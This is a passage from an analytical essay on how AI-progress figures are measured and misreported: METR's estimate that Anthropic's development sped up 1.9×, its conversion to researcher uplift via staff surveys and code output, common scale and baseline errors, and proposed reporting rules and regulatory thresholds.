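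METR's baseline is an average over 19 months, which isn't necessarily the fastest sustained rate. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. If Anthropic had sustained a hypothetical 18 points a year for part of the earlier period, the ratio to compare with the threshold would be 1.6, not 1.9. The true ratio could also be higher than 1.9, because if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, the pace without it was below 15 points.

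The second condition is also ambiguous. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Whether that meets the threshold depends on whether AI must account for the entire doubling or only most of it.

Anthropic's statements crossed the factor-of-2 mark within three months. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but said the models might already have crossed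 the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company's document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that this model had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about expected progress and the earlier document is about a single model. A headline that Anthropic's AI "has doubled the speed of research" would not fit either statement very well.

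### What doubles when progress doubles

A pace of 15 index points a year that becomes 30 has doubled. The same change looks different on another scale. With Epoch AI's rough conversion of 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, and a starting horizon of one hour, it would look like this:

| Measure | Old pace | New pace | New pace divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points gained in a year | 15 | 30 | 2 |
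| Doublings of the time horizon in a year | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Yearly growth factor of the time horizon | 8× | 64× | 8 |
| Hours added to the horizon in the first year | 7 | 63 | 9 |

Progress is twice, eight times or nine times as fast, depending on the row.

Even a steady trend seems to accelerate when progress is measured in hours. At the old pace, the horizon goes from 1 hour to 8 hours in the first year and to 64 in the second. It gains 7 hours and then 56, while the index rises by 15 points in both years. Measured in hours, the speed of progress would double every four months even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

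METR's doubling is a change in the slope of the index, so it is a real departure from the earlier trend on that scale. The index converts only loosely to time horizons. At 5 points per doubling, 29 points a year would make horizons grow about 56× a year, much faster than the 10× that METR measured on its newest tasks. METR measured that 10× on different tasks and models from the ones behind AECI.

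### Cotra's conversion to research labour

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argued that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. Her calculation has three steps.

It begins by treating capability as effective compute. Suppose training compute and software each contribute one unit of its logarithmic growth a year:

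1 (compute) + 1 (software) = 2.

Doubling the total means reaching 4. Training compute hasn't sped up, so it still contributes 1, and software has to supply the rest:

1 (compute) + 3 (software) = 4.

Software must therefore improve three times as fast. In general, the required factor is 1 + 1/s, where s is software's share of the earlier growth. If software supplied two thirds of that growth, the factor is 2.5. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a share between a half and two thirds.

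"Three times as fast" also refers to the logarithmic growth rate here. If compute grows 5× a year and software efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, and doubling that rate means growing 15², or 225×, a year. With compute still growing 5×, software efficiency would have to improve 45× a year. Software contributes only about 40% of the original logarithmic growth, so its logarithmic growth rate would have to rise by a factor of 3.5, a little above Cotra's range.

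In the second step, she asks how much more labour would produce that much software progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so she uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on several inputs. If labour L and experiment compute E are equally important, research output R is

R = L^0.5 × E^0.5.

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling R takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra widened the software range to 2×–3× because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, so the labour range is 4×–9×.

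Her third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and extra compute made up for this growing difficulty. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace.

Suppose that at the old pace the labour needed per discovery rose 1.5× a year (an invented figure), and that normal growth covered it. If software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, the labour needed rises by 1.5^2.5, or about 2.8×, a year. AI has to supply the remaining factor of about 1.8× a year, so an initial uplift of 6.3× would need to reach 8.5× after six months and 11.5× after a year. Cotra guesses that the present uplift is around 10×, but calls this very uncertain.

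Her 10× is a serial uplift, meaning each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Ten times as many researchers would help less, because people in a large team have to coordinate and some tasks can't start until others finish.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table starts from the simplest case, in which software must improve three times as fast and labour must rise 9×, and changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the third step.

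| Assumption in the simplest case | Alternative | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| A tenfold rise in effective compute always adds the same number of index points | It now adds 1.5 times as many | 2.8× |
| Software supplied half of earlier growth | It supplied two thirds | 6.3× |
| Software supplied half of earlier growth | It supplied one third | 16× |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.5 | The exponent is 0.55 | 7.4× |
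| Experiment compute stayed on its old path | It is at twice that level | 4.5× |
| AI caused all of the acceleration | AI caused 80% of it | 6.8× |
| AI caused all of the acceleration | A new training method caused it | no extra labour |

The first row describes a serious possibility, because index points and effective compute had already diverged when reasoning models arrived. The row on experiment compute matters because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that may not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

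The Cobb-Douglas formula could also be wrong. It assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for limited compute. If researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish, no amount of labour would triple their output, and a true doubling of overall progress would have to come from something other than extra labour.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Months before METR's assessment, people were already arguing over Anthropic's report that its typical engineer merged 8× as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

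METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what 8× more code implies about research. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The uplift depends heavily on how much of their time they are assumed to spend coding. It would be 1.9× at 30% and 4.3× at 70%.

Kwa found that another assumption hardly matters, which is how well extra code can replace other research work. In economics this is the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means that code is of little use without more of everything else, and a high σ means that researchers can do more coding in place of other work. For each value, he calculated what must have happened for code output to rise 8×:

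| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

When σ is low, researchers move their time to other work, so the 8× requires an enormous speed-up in coding. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The effects of the time spent coding and the size of the speed-up nearly cancel out.

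The estimate falls to between 2.3× and 2.7× if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It falls further if AI writes longer programs to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the 8× by 1.83 gives 4.4×, which Kwa's model converts to an uplift of about 2×. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for drawing a project's dependencies and an entire statistical analysis redone for one sanity check.

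He concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, with a central estimate of 2.5×. Others at METR disagreed, and one thought he was inferring too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, the 8× figure falls to about 2.7×, and the uplift is only 1.6×.

Kwa and Cotra mean different things by "2×". Kwa estimated that a 2× speed-up in research and development would take about 3.5× researcher uplift, using an exponent of 0.55 for labour. That calculation has no separate term for growth in training compute. Under Cotra's first step, doubling software progress alone raises the total from 1 + 1 to 1 + 2, so overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast. If Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress, 3.5× uplift would fall well short of it.

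### What staff say about their own speed

The largest uplift figure is about 12×, which Cotra reports as an informal estimate by Anthropic staff of the help they get from internal models. She thinks this fits her estimate of 10× surprisingly well. Earlier surveys gave lower numbers. The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 survey was 4×, according to Kwa.

METR (2026) published its own survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers in May. The median participant reported working 3× as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4× to 2×, depending on the question. METR expected the increase in speed to overstate the increase in value. For example, a person may make a chart in a tenth of the time, but this adds little value if they don't need the chart.

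With Cotra's first two steps in reverse, equal shares and equal exponents, the reported uplifts imply quite different effects on overall progress:

| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, value of work | 1.4× to 2× | 1.2× to 1.4× | 1.1× to 1.2× |
| Kwa, coding agents alone | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Anthropic survey, March 2026 | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
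| Anthropic staff, informal | 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

Only the informal reports imply a doubling. The table does not account for ideas getting harder to find, which would lower the figures in the last two columns. It also treats every answer as accurate and as an uplift to all of a researcher's work.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the second assumption. If 4× is a serial uplift, having AI would be as useful to Anthropic's technical staff as working four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay considers that very unlikely. An employee who answers "4×" may have been thinking of coding, or of the tasks on which AI helps most.

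Such answers may be unreliable even when the question is clear. In METR's early-2025 trial, researchers randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

Inexperience with the tools was part of the reason, and AI has improved greatly since then. METR later couldn't run a similar trial because too many developers were unwilling to work without AI. This suggests that AI had become much more useful to them, but doesn't show how much more. The developers in the earlier trial overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5 (1.2 divided by 0.8), and the same error would reduce Anthropic's 12× to 8×. But we have no particular reason to expect the same error, and there is no recent trial to use instead.

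In May 2026, METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026). METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. The same weaknesses would apply to a survey that showed a very large uplift, so the 12× figure should be treated with as much caution as the earlier reassuring answers.

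### Sceptical readings

The strongest alternative to METR's explanation is that Anthropic caught up late with a method OpenAI already had. After the assessment appeared, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it originally did.

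If large-scale reasoning training explains both changes, Anthropic's new pace needn't involve any uplift to its researchers. METR's view of late 2025 gives this some support, as does Kwa's account of the code data. In that account, output per contributor in the last quarter of 2025 was only 2.5× its old level, which by the conversions above implies an uplift of 1.6× and overall progress only 1.1× as fast.

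However, Anthropic's earlier pace doesn't look like that of a company without reasoning training. Its models gained almost 12 points on Epoch AI's index in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 18 points a year. That is faster than the reasoning-model frontier's 14 points a year, though two models give only a rough rate. METR also distinguished what caused the original speed-up from what explains the current pace, and attributed mainly the second to AI. Late adoption of reasoning training could explain why progress sped up in 2025 without explaining why it was still fast a year later. METR's reasons for favouring AI as the explanation are redacted, so outsiders can't judge how well they answer this objection.

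Another possibility is that one large model explains much of the change. Anthropic's Mythos models are bigger than its Opus models, and a jump in size can look like a faster rate of progress. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. He thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule this out.

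dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos fitted the data well if the slope also rose, to 1.63 times its earlier value. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research made it 1.69 times. On this reading there is still an acceleration, but it is smaller than 1.9× and some of the gain came from a one-off step. dprkay leaned towards a pace of about 1.5× for much of 2026 and 2× only recently, and also thought the whole pattern might be noise.

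Hiring is another possible cause besides AI. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted named hiring among the main reasons for faster progress. Anthropic redacted another researcher's favoured explanation, revealing only that it was a "non-AI factor".

### Alarmed readings

Other readers thought the assessment's headline understated what was happening. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted the headline to a 1.7× speed-up due to AI. By that estimate, reality was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

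All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as a system that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without. They stress that a 1.7× speed-up of overall progress is a much larger change than a 1.7× increase in employees' productivity, for the same reasons Cotra gives.

The shortest forecasts assume that the acceleration compounds. Cotra argues that if better models keep speeding up the research that produces them, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites METR's finding as one reason he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

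Such extrapolations depend on how quickly AI's contribution has been growing, which METR's headline doesn't provide. Lifland and colleagues considered a case in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. The extra speed then grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold, in six months. If it kept growing at that rate, progress would be almost ten times as fast by November 2027. If the figure for May was really 1.4, the same calculation gives only about three times as fast. (This is a simple illustration, not their model.) A difference of 0.2 in the figure for one past month changes the forecast by a factor of three, and the range METR considered plausible for the present pace is much wider than 0.2.

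The assessment was also less of a break with earlier evidence than the reaction suggests. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documents for recent models had already given estimates of at least 1.5× and about 1.7×. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9×, a change well within the uncertainty. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting, though he thought shorter forecasts were right.

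Some retellings made stronger claims than METR did. Linch wrote that METR attributed "almost all" of the acceleration to AI, though METR's guess was perhaps 80%, and called the finding "a 2x acceleration of AI capabilities". METR had estimated the slope of one company's scores on well-specified tasks, but a reader could take Linch's phrase to mean that models had become twice as capable, or that the whole industry had sped up.

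## What the errors have in common and how to report progress clearly

Most of the numbers behind these eight claims were reasonable measurements. The errors came when people used a number to describe a quantity it didn't measure, or repeated it without the conditions under which it held.

Even a single test score has many such conditions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts. In simplified form, he writes a score as

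score = h(capability; prompting, budget, judge) + error,

where the function h depends on the benchmark and its version. A score can rise because the model is more capable. It can also rise because the testers improved the prompts, let the model spend more, changed the judge or revised the test. Anyone who treats the whole rise as a gain in capability is assuming that everything else stayed the same.

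### Five types of error

Several of the claims led to more than one mistake, so the table gives the main one for each.

| Claim | What it measured | What people took it to mean | Main error | Size of the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute doubles every 3.4 months | Operations in the largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 | AI performance doubles every 3.4 months | An input read as an output | Unknown for performance; 14× too high as a forecast of GPT-4's compute |
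| Algorithms improve threefold a year | Compute or cost needed to reach a fixed result | The best models improve threefold a year | A catch-up rate read as a frontier rate | Unknown, because nobody has measured the frontier rate |
| AI gets ten times cheaper each year | Lowest price for a given level of performance | The best AI gets ten times cheaper each year | A catch-up rate read as a frontier rate | OpenAI's flagship price about halved in 3.5 years, when 10× a year would have cut it 3,000-fold |
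| Effective compute will grow by five OOMs in four years | A forecast of compute multiplied by efficiency | A second jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | One factor counted twice, in some calculations of this kind | 3.3× too high after three years if better chips count twice |
| Time horizons double every seven months | Human time for tasks, mostly in software, that AI completes half the time | AI gets twice as good every seven months | A ratio on a scale that has none | Unknown for ability; horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter |
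| The capabilities index rises 14 points a year, up from 6 | Record scores on a changing set of tests | General ability grows more than twice as fast as before | A changed test read as a change in the world | Unknown; steeper new tests might make 6 points look like 8 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue is $50 billion, not $70 billion | The same sales under two accounting methods | Demand for AI has fallen | A changed accounting rule read as a change in the world | An apparent fall of 29% when the run rate was flat |
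| Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as before | The slope of one company's scores against an earlier period | All AI progress is twice as fast as a year ago | A changed baseline or sample read as a change in the world | 1.4× instead of 1.9× with all developers' models included |

A catch-up rate is the right number for some questions, but it is an error to quote either a catch-up rate or a frontier rate without saying which it is.

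A bad choice of scale can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose last year's best model answered 90% of a test correctly and a cheap one answered 60%, and this year's best and cheap models score 99% and 94%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 5, but the cheap model used to make four times as many mistakes as the best one and now makes six times as many. Cheap models therefore seem to be catching up if we compare the difference in scores, but falling behind if we compare the ratio of mistakes.

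*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. On any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score, the gap between two developers eventually closes, even if one's spending on training grows exponentially and the other's stays flat. On some measures without a maximum, the gap never closes. In the paper's example, a software engineer checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be accurate, so a more expensive model hardly helps once accuracy is near 100%. Another engineer wants the agent to handle tasks that are as long as possible, and keeps gaining from larger models.

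The two measures suggest opposite policies. If cheap models catch up, regulators have to deal with many developers, whereas if they don't, the most powerful AI stays with a few rich companies. An official who picks a percentage score because it is familiar has unknowingly assumed that cheap models catch up.

People can double-count evidence, just as they can double-count compute or revenue. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 results were equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. A time-horizon chart, a forecast based on it and a news story about the forecast are still one piece of evidence, even if all three support the same conclusion.

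### Errors that inflate progress, hide it or only move the level

The same mistake can exaggerate progress in one year and hide it in another. Treating training compute as a measure of performance made AI seem to improve implausibly fast in the 2010s. In 2025 it would have made GPT-5 look like a step backwards. Counting better chips twice always inflates a forecast, while scores near a benchmark's maximum hide progress. A reader therefore can't correct for these errors by discounting every large number.

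Other errors change a level without changing the trend. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR's Thomas Kwa says an ordinary average of people's times on a task would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean METR uses. If using the ordinary average lengthened every task equally, the doubling time wouldn't change. But at 131 days per doubling, the forecast date for AI reaching a given horizon would move by about six weeks.

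A new version of a test can change the trend too. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new task sets. Each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. This alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137. METR's estimate fell from 165 to 131 days when it changed the tasks, so most of that apparent acceleration may have come from the new tasks, though seven models are too few to be sure.

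### Seven rules

Each of these rules would have prevented, or at least exposed, one of the errors above.

1. Name the quantity before the number. "Training compute doubles every 3.4 months" is harder to misread than "AI doubles every 3.4 months".
2. Say what stays fixed. "The price of matching GPT-4's score" is clearly not the price of the best model.
3. Give the period, the baseline and the sample. With the dates and the company in the sentence, "twice as fast" can't easily become a claim about the whole industry since last year.
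4. State the rate as a yearly factor, with its range. This makes 7 months and 3.5 months comparable with each other and with figures for compute and price.
5. Say whether the figure includes hardware. Forecasters then know whether they can multiply it by growth in chip performance.
6. Report cost and human time beside every score. A reader can then see whether a better result came from a better model or a bigger budget.
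7. Never convert one quantity into another without showing the conversion. Anyone who turns a time horizon into "ability" would have to write down the missing step.

The first rule applies even to figures that seem self-explanatory. A SWE-bench Verified score is the share of problems for which a model's code passes automatic tests, though the benchmark is usually described as a test of whether models can fix real software problems. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of the software would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written solutions that pass. A model that scores 80% may therefore fix closer to 40% of the problems to a maintainer's satisfaction.

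A proposal by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) shows why the second rule matters. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, they suggest 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research, including the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. Their summary describes this measure as directly tracking AI progress, but they also point out that the compute needed to reach 50% on a test could fall every year while the best score stayed at 75%. The measure's name should therefore include the fixed score.

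They propose reporting this decline as a percentage, which works poorly for large gains. A threefold gain is a reduction of 67%, a tenfold gain 90%, and a thirtyfold gain 97%. The last two percentages look almost the same, although a thirtyfold gain is three times as large as a tenfold one. Reporting gains as yearly factors avoids this problem.

Ranges are also easier to judge when they are written as yearly factors. In his work on whether AI could speed up its own development, Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result in image classification halves every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. That is a factor of 2.5× per year, with a range from 1.4× to 8×. A reader who sees only "every 9 months" would probably think the estimate is much more precise than it is.

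The fourth rule needs two exceptions. If the data cover only a few months, the report should give the observed change and its dates. For index scores, it should give points per year. Phrases like "twice as fast" should also name the scale. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* does this well by calling growth of 10× a year twice as fast "in log space" as 3.3×.

Under the fifth rule, a report should also state whether a compute figure is the number of operations the chips performed or the most they could have performed. Even in well-optimised training runs, chips typically perform only 35% to 50% of the operations they could.

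### Scores with their costs and human times

Some testers already follow much of the sixth rule. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, publishes the cost and duration of its public tests, along with the models' answers and their scores on individual tasks. It calculates costs from retail prices, because outsiders can check those, and caps each run at $10,000. When it tests a model with two kinds of supporting software, it labels the results and reports them separately.

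*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, gives the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 as 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. It also reports that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each task. From these three facts together, a reader can tell that the winning program was cheap to run but still far from solving puzzles that ordinary people can solve.

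Even a cost can mislead without a description of the test. A survey of ARC-AGI results put the cost per task at $4,500 for OpenAI's o3 and $12 for GPT-5.2 a year later. The cost fell by a factor of nearly 400, but the survey attributes most of the drop to running fewer attempts in parallel. Quoting it as the falling price of intelligence would mix a change in the model with a change in the procedure.

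METR researcher Tom Cunningham's survey of ways to measure AI agents (METR, 2026) helps with choosing what to report. If extra spending barely improves a model's score, the score at one reasonable budget is enough. If the score keeps rising with spending, a single score depends on an arbitrary choice of budget, so testers should report a curve, or at least scores at several budgets. They can also choose a target score and report the lowest cost of reaching it, though this doesn't work if the model never reaches that score.

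The survey describes combining cost and success by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $5 per correct answer. One that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time costs $4 per correct answer, so the more expensive model is the better buy. The calculation assumes that retries are independent and that the user can recognise a correct answer for free, which is often false for the messy work that AI does worst.

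Human time is harder to collect because testers have to pay people to do the tasks. In an online discussion of METR's graph, one commenter proposed that every benchmark include human results, with the people's skill, time and market rate. The commenter also wanted every AI result to include its cost and duration. Researchers could then calculate time horizons from many benchmarks instead of relying so heavily on METR's. Another commenter wanted a second time horizon based on how hard tasks are for a person with AI help.

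This is probably too much to ask of every small benchmark. Many tests in law or medicine would need expensive experts, and a baseline from a few hurried volunteers could be worse than none. A reasonable minimum is to always report the cost of each AI result, and to report human times where the testers have them, along with the number of people timed and their skill level. METR also notes that some comparisons with people stop working once agents beat them at every budget, but the ratio of human cost to AI cost still works in that case.

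### Conversions that a reader can check

Anthropic's safety policy gives a good example of a conversion when it explains "double the rate of progress". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the explanation. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold over some period, effective compute grows 9×, and at double the rate it would grow 81× in the same period. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. Readers who disagree with the assumptions can still see that the doubling applies to the exponent.

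US financial regulation has required something similar for more than twenty years. Under Regulation G, a public company that publishes a financial measure that doesn't follow standard accounting rules must also give the closest standard measure and a reconciliation of the two. The company can still publicize a profit figure that excludes some expenses, but investors can see which ones it left out.

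A one-line reconciliation would have helped with OpenAI's revenue in September: a run rate of $50 billion, plus $20 billion from counting partner sales in full, equals $70 billion. Regulation G wouldn't necessarily have required this, since privately held companies don't have to comply. The rule also excludes operating statistics, such as benchmark scores and time horizons. But the principle of reconciling figures applies well to AI. A developer with its own capabilities index could also publish its models' scores on a public index, so that outsiders could estimate how the two relate.

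Such links between measures need more data than people tend to use. Costa calculated that detecting a 10% difference in slope between two versions of a test would require roughly 23 to 31 models scored on both. He had seven for METR's tasks and six for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. For those six models, the slope was 0.98 when he converted the scores to log-odds and 1.98 when he took their plain logarithms. So the gaps between models either stayed about the same or doubled, depending on the formula. Anyone reporting a conversion should give the formula as well as the result.

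Some conversions need data that nobody has collected. Kwa explains that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require recording how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves, for tasks of different lengths. Until someone does that, the honest course is to report the time horizon without converting it.

### Three claims rewritten

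Coast FM reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR's original post gave enough information for a better version:

> Between 2019 and March 2025, the length of the tasks that the best AI models could complete with a 50% success rate grew about 3.3× a year, where length is the time the tasks take people. METR was fairly confident that the rate was between 2× and 16× a year. The tasks were mostly in software, and the models' budgets were large enough that increasing them would have helped little.

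METR originally said it expected one to four doublings a year, or 2× to 16×, a range wide enough to include the later estimates of 6.9× and 10× a year. Those estimates may show a real acceleration, but they don't contradict METR's original statement.

Sam Altman's claim was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10× every 12 months. With the evidence available when he made it, it could have read:

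Between March 2023 and February 2025, the lowest price per token for a model that matched GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by a factor of about 17 a year. For other tests and scores, prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year. Cheaper chips and competition account for some of the fall. The cost of a whole task may have fallen more slowly, because newer models can use more tokens.

This version doesn't make Altman wrong, since 10× is inside the range, though near the bottom of it.

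The third claim is Linch's description of METR's work at Anthropic as finding "a 2x acceleration of AI capabilities". It becomes:

> Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, gained points on the company's own capabilities index 1.9× as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×). The index covers well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but most of its best evidence is not public.

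None of the three fully satisfies the rules. The first two lack a cost per task, and the third lacks both costs and human times. Writers could mention these omissions when they quote the numbers, and publishers could add the missing data.

### Will anyone read the longer versions?

All three rewrites are several times as long as the originals, and most people will never read them. METR's experience suggests that caveats tend to get lost as a claim spreads. METR worded its first post carefully, and Kwa published a note on common misreadings of the time horizon in January 2026, but Coast FM still ran its story about a month later.

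The most useful correction adds no words. "The software tasks AI can complete half the time double in length every seven months" has 15 words, as many as the equivalent part of Coast FM's sentence. It includes the quantity, the kind of task and the success rate, and leaves out only the period and the range. A writer with room for one sentence should put the conditions in its subject, where an editor can't cut them as easily as a caveat at the end.

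The remaining details can go in a note or table beside the number. Epoch AI's dashboard does something like this. It shows the quantity and usually the start date next to a rate, and lets readers switch the rate between a yearly factor, a doubling time and orders of magnitude. Journalists may still shorten the claim badly, but other people can point to the correct version.

### Secret compute

AI companies keep much of the relevant data private. Costa found no training-compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed models in his sample, including every closed model from 2026. All 35 open models had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven models had both, far too few to work out how compute relates to task length. His sample isn't a complete list of models, but the pattern is probably similar for models outside it.

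Which compute figures are missing depends on which companies choose to disclose them, so a trend fitted to the models with known compute may mostly describe open and older models. The third rule helps a little, because a writer who has to give the sample would say "among models with public compute estimates" instead of "for AI".

The need for secrecy is a good objection to requiring companies to publish everything, but not to the rules as a whole. A company can name its quantity, its baseline and its accounting method without revealing anything about its next model. It can also publish growth factors while keeping the absolute levels secret.

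For more sensitive data, Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports to governments, possibly followed by totals for the whole industry. They consider compute efficiency fairly safe to share, and information about how AI influences high-stakes decisions much more sensitive. Industry totals protect confidentiality less well when few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. An average can also hide what officials want to know, such as whether one company has suddenly sped up. An independent auditor with access to each company's data would be better at detecting such changes, but the public may then have to take the most important reasons for the auditor's conclusions on trust, as with METR's redacted assessment.

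### One number for officials

Officials often need a single number to specify when a requirement in a law or safety policy begins. Anterola and colleagues propose one for the automation of AI research. They divide a company's recent gain on a capabilities index, in points per year, by its earlier trend. The company crosses the threshold if the ratio is at least 5 over at least three months.

This is a proper use of an index, because it compares only rates of change. They also insist on a fixed baseline period. If the baseline moved forward each year, a company whose progress kept accelerating could raise its own baseline and never appear to break the trend.

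They tried the calculation on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, using scores read off a chart. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos, the index rose 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so the ratio was 2.7. Starting from Opus 4.6 gave a ratio of 3.3, but over only two months. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, over a longer period and with a different baseline. All three ratios are below 5, but they differ too much to tell an official whether the pace of progress had doubled or tripled.

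The proposal combines the companies' existing thresholds, which differ in form. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, and Anthropic's to double the normal pace for a year. Anterola and colleagues show that these can amount to the same extra progress. Three months at five times the normal pace gives 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual, and a year at double the pace also gives 12 extra months' worth. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number or baseline, so nobody outside the company could tell when the company had crossed it.

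However, the thresholds aren't interchangeable even though their totals are equal. A company that progressed at four times its old pace for three years would gain nine extra years of progress but never reach a ratio of 5. The authors intend their threshold as a minimum that every company could accept, but a better version would also trigger on accumulated extra progress.

A single number is defensible when it answers one question and its definition includes how to calculate it. Officials deciding when to inspect a company's research could use a ratio like this one. They would need a catch-up rate to judge how widely a dangerous capability will spread, and a cost per task to plan the cost of public services. Costa looked at 16 ways of measuring AI progress and found none that could replace the others.
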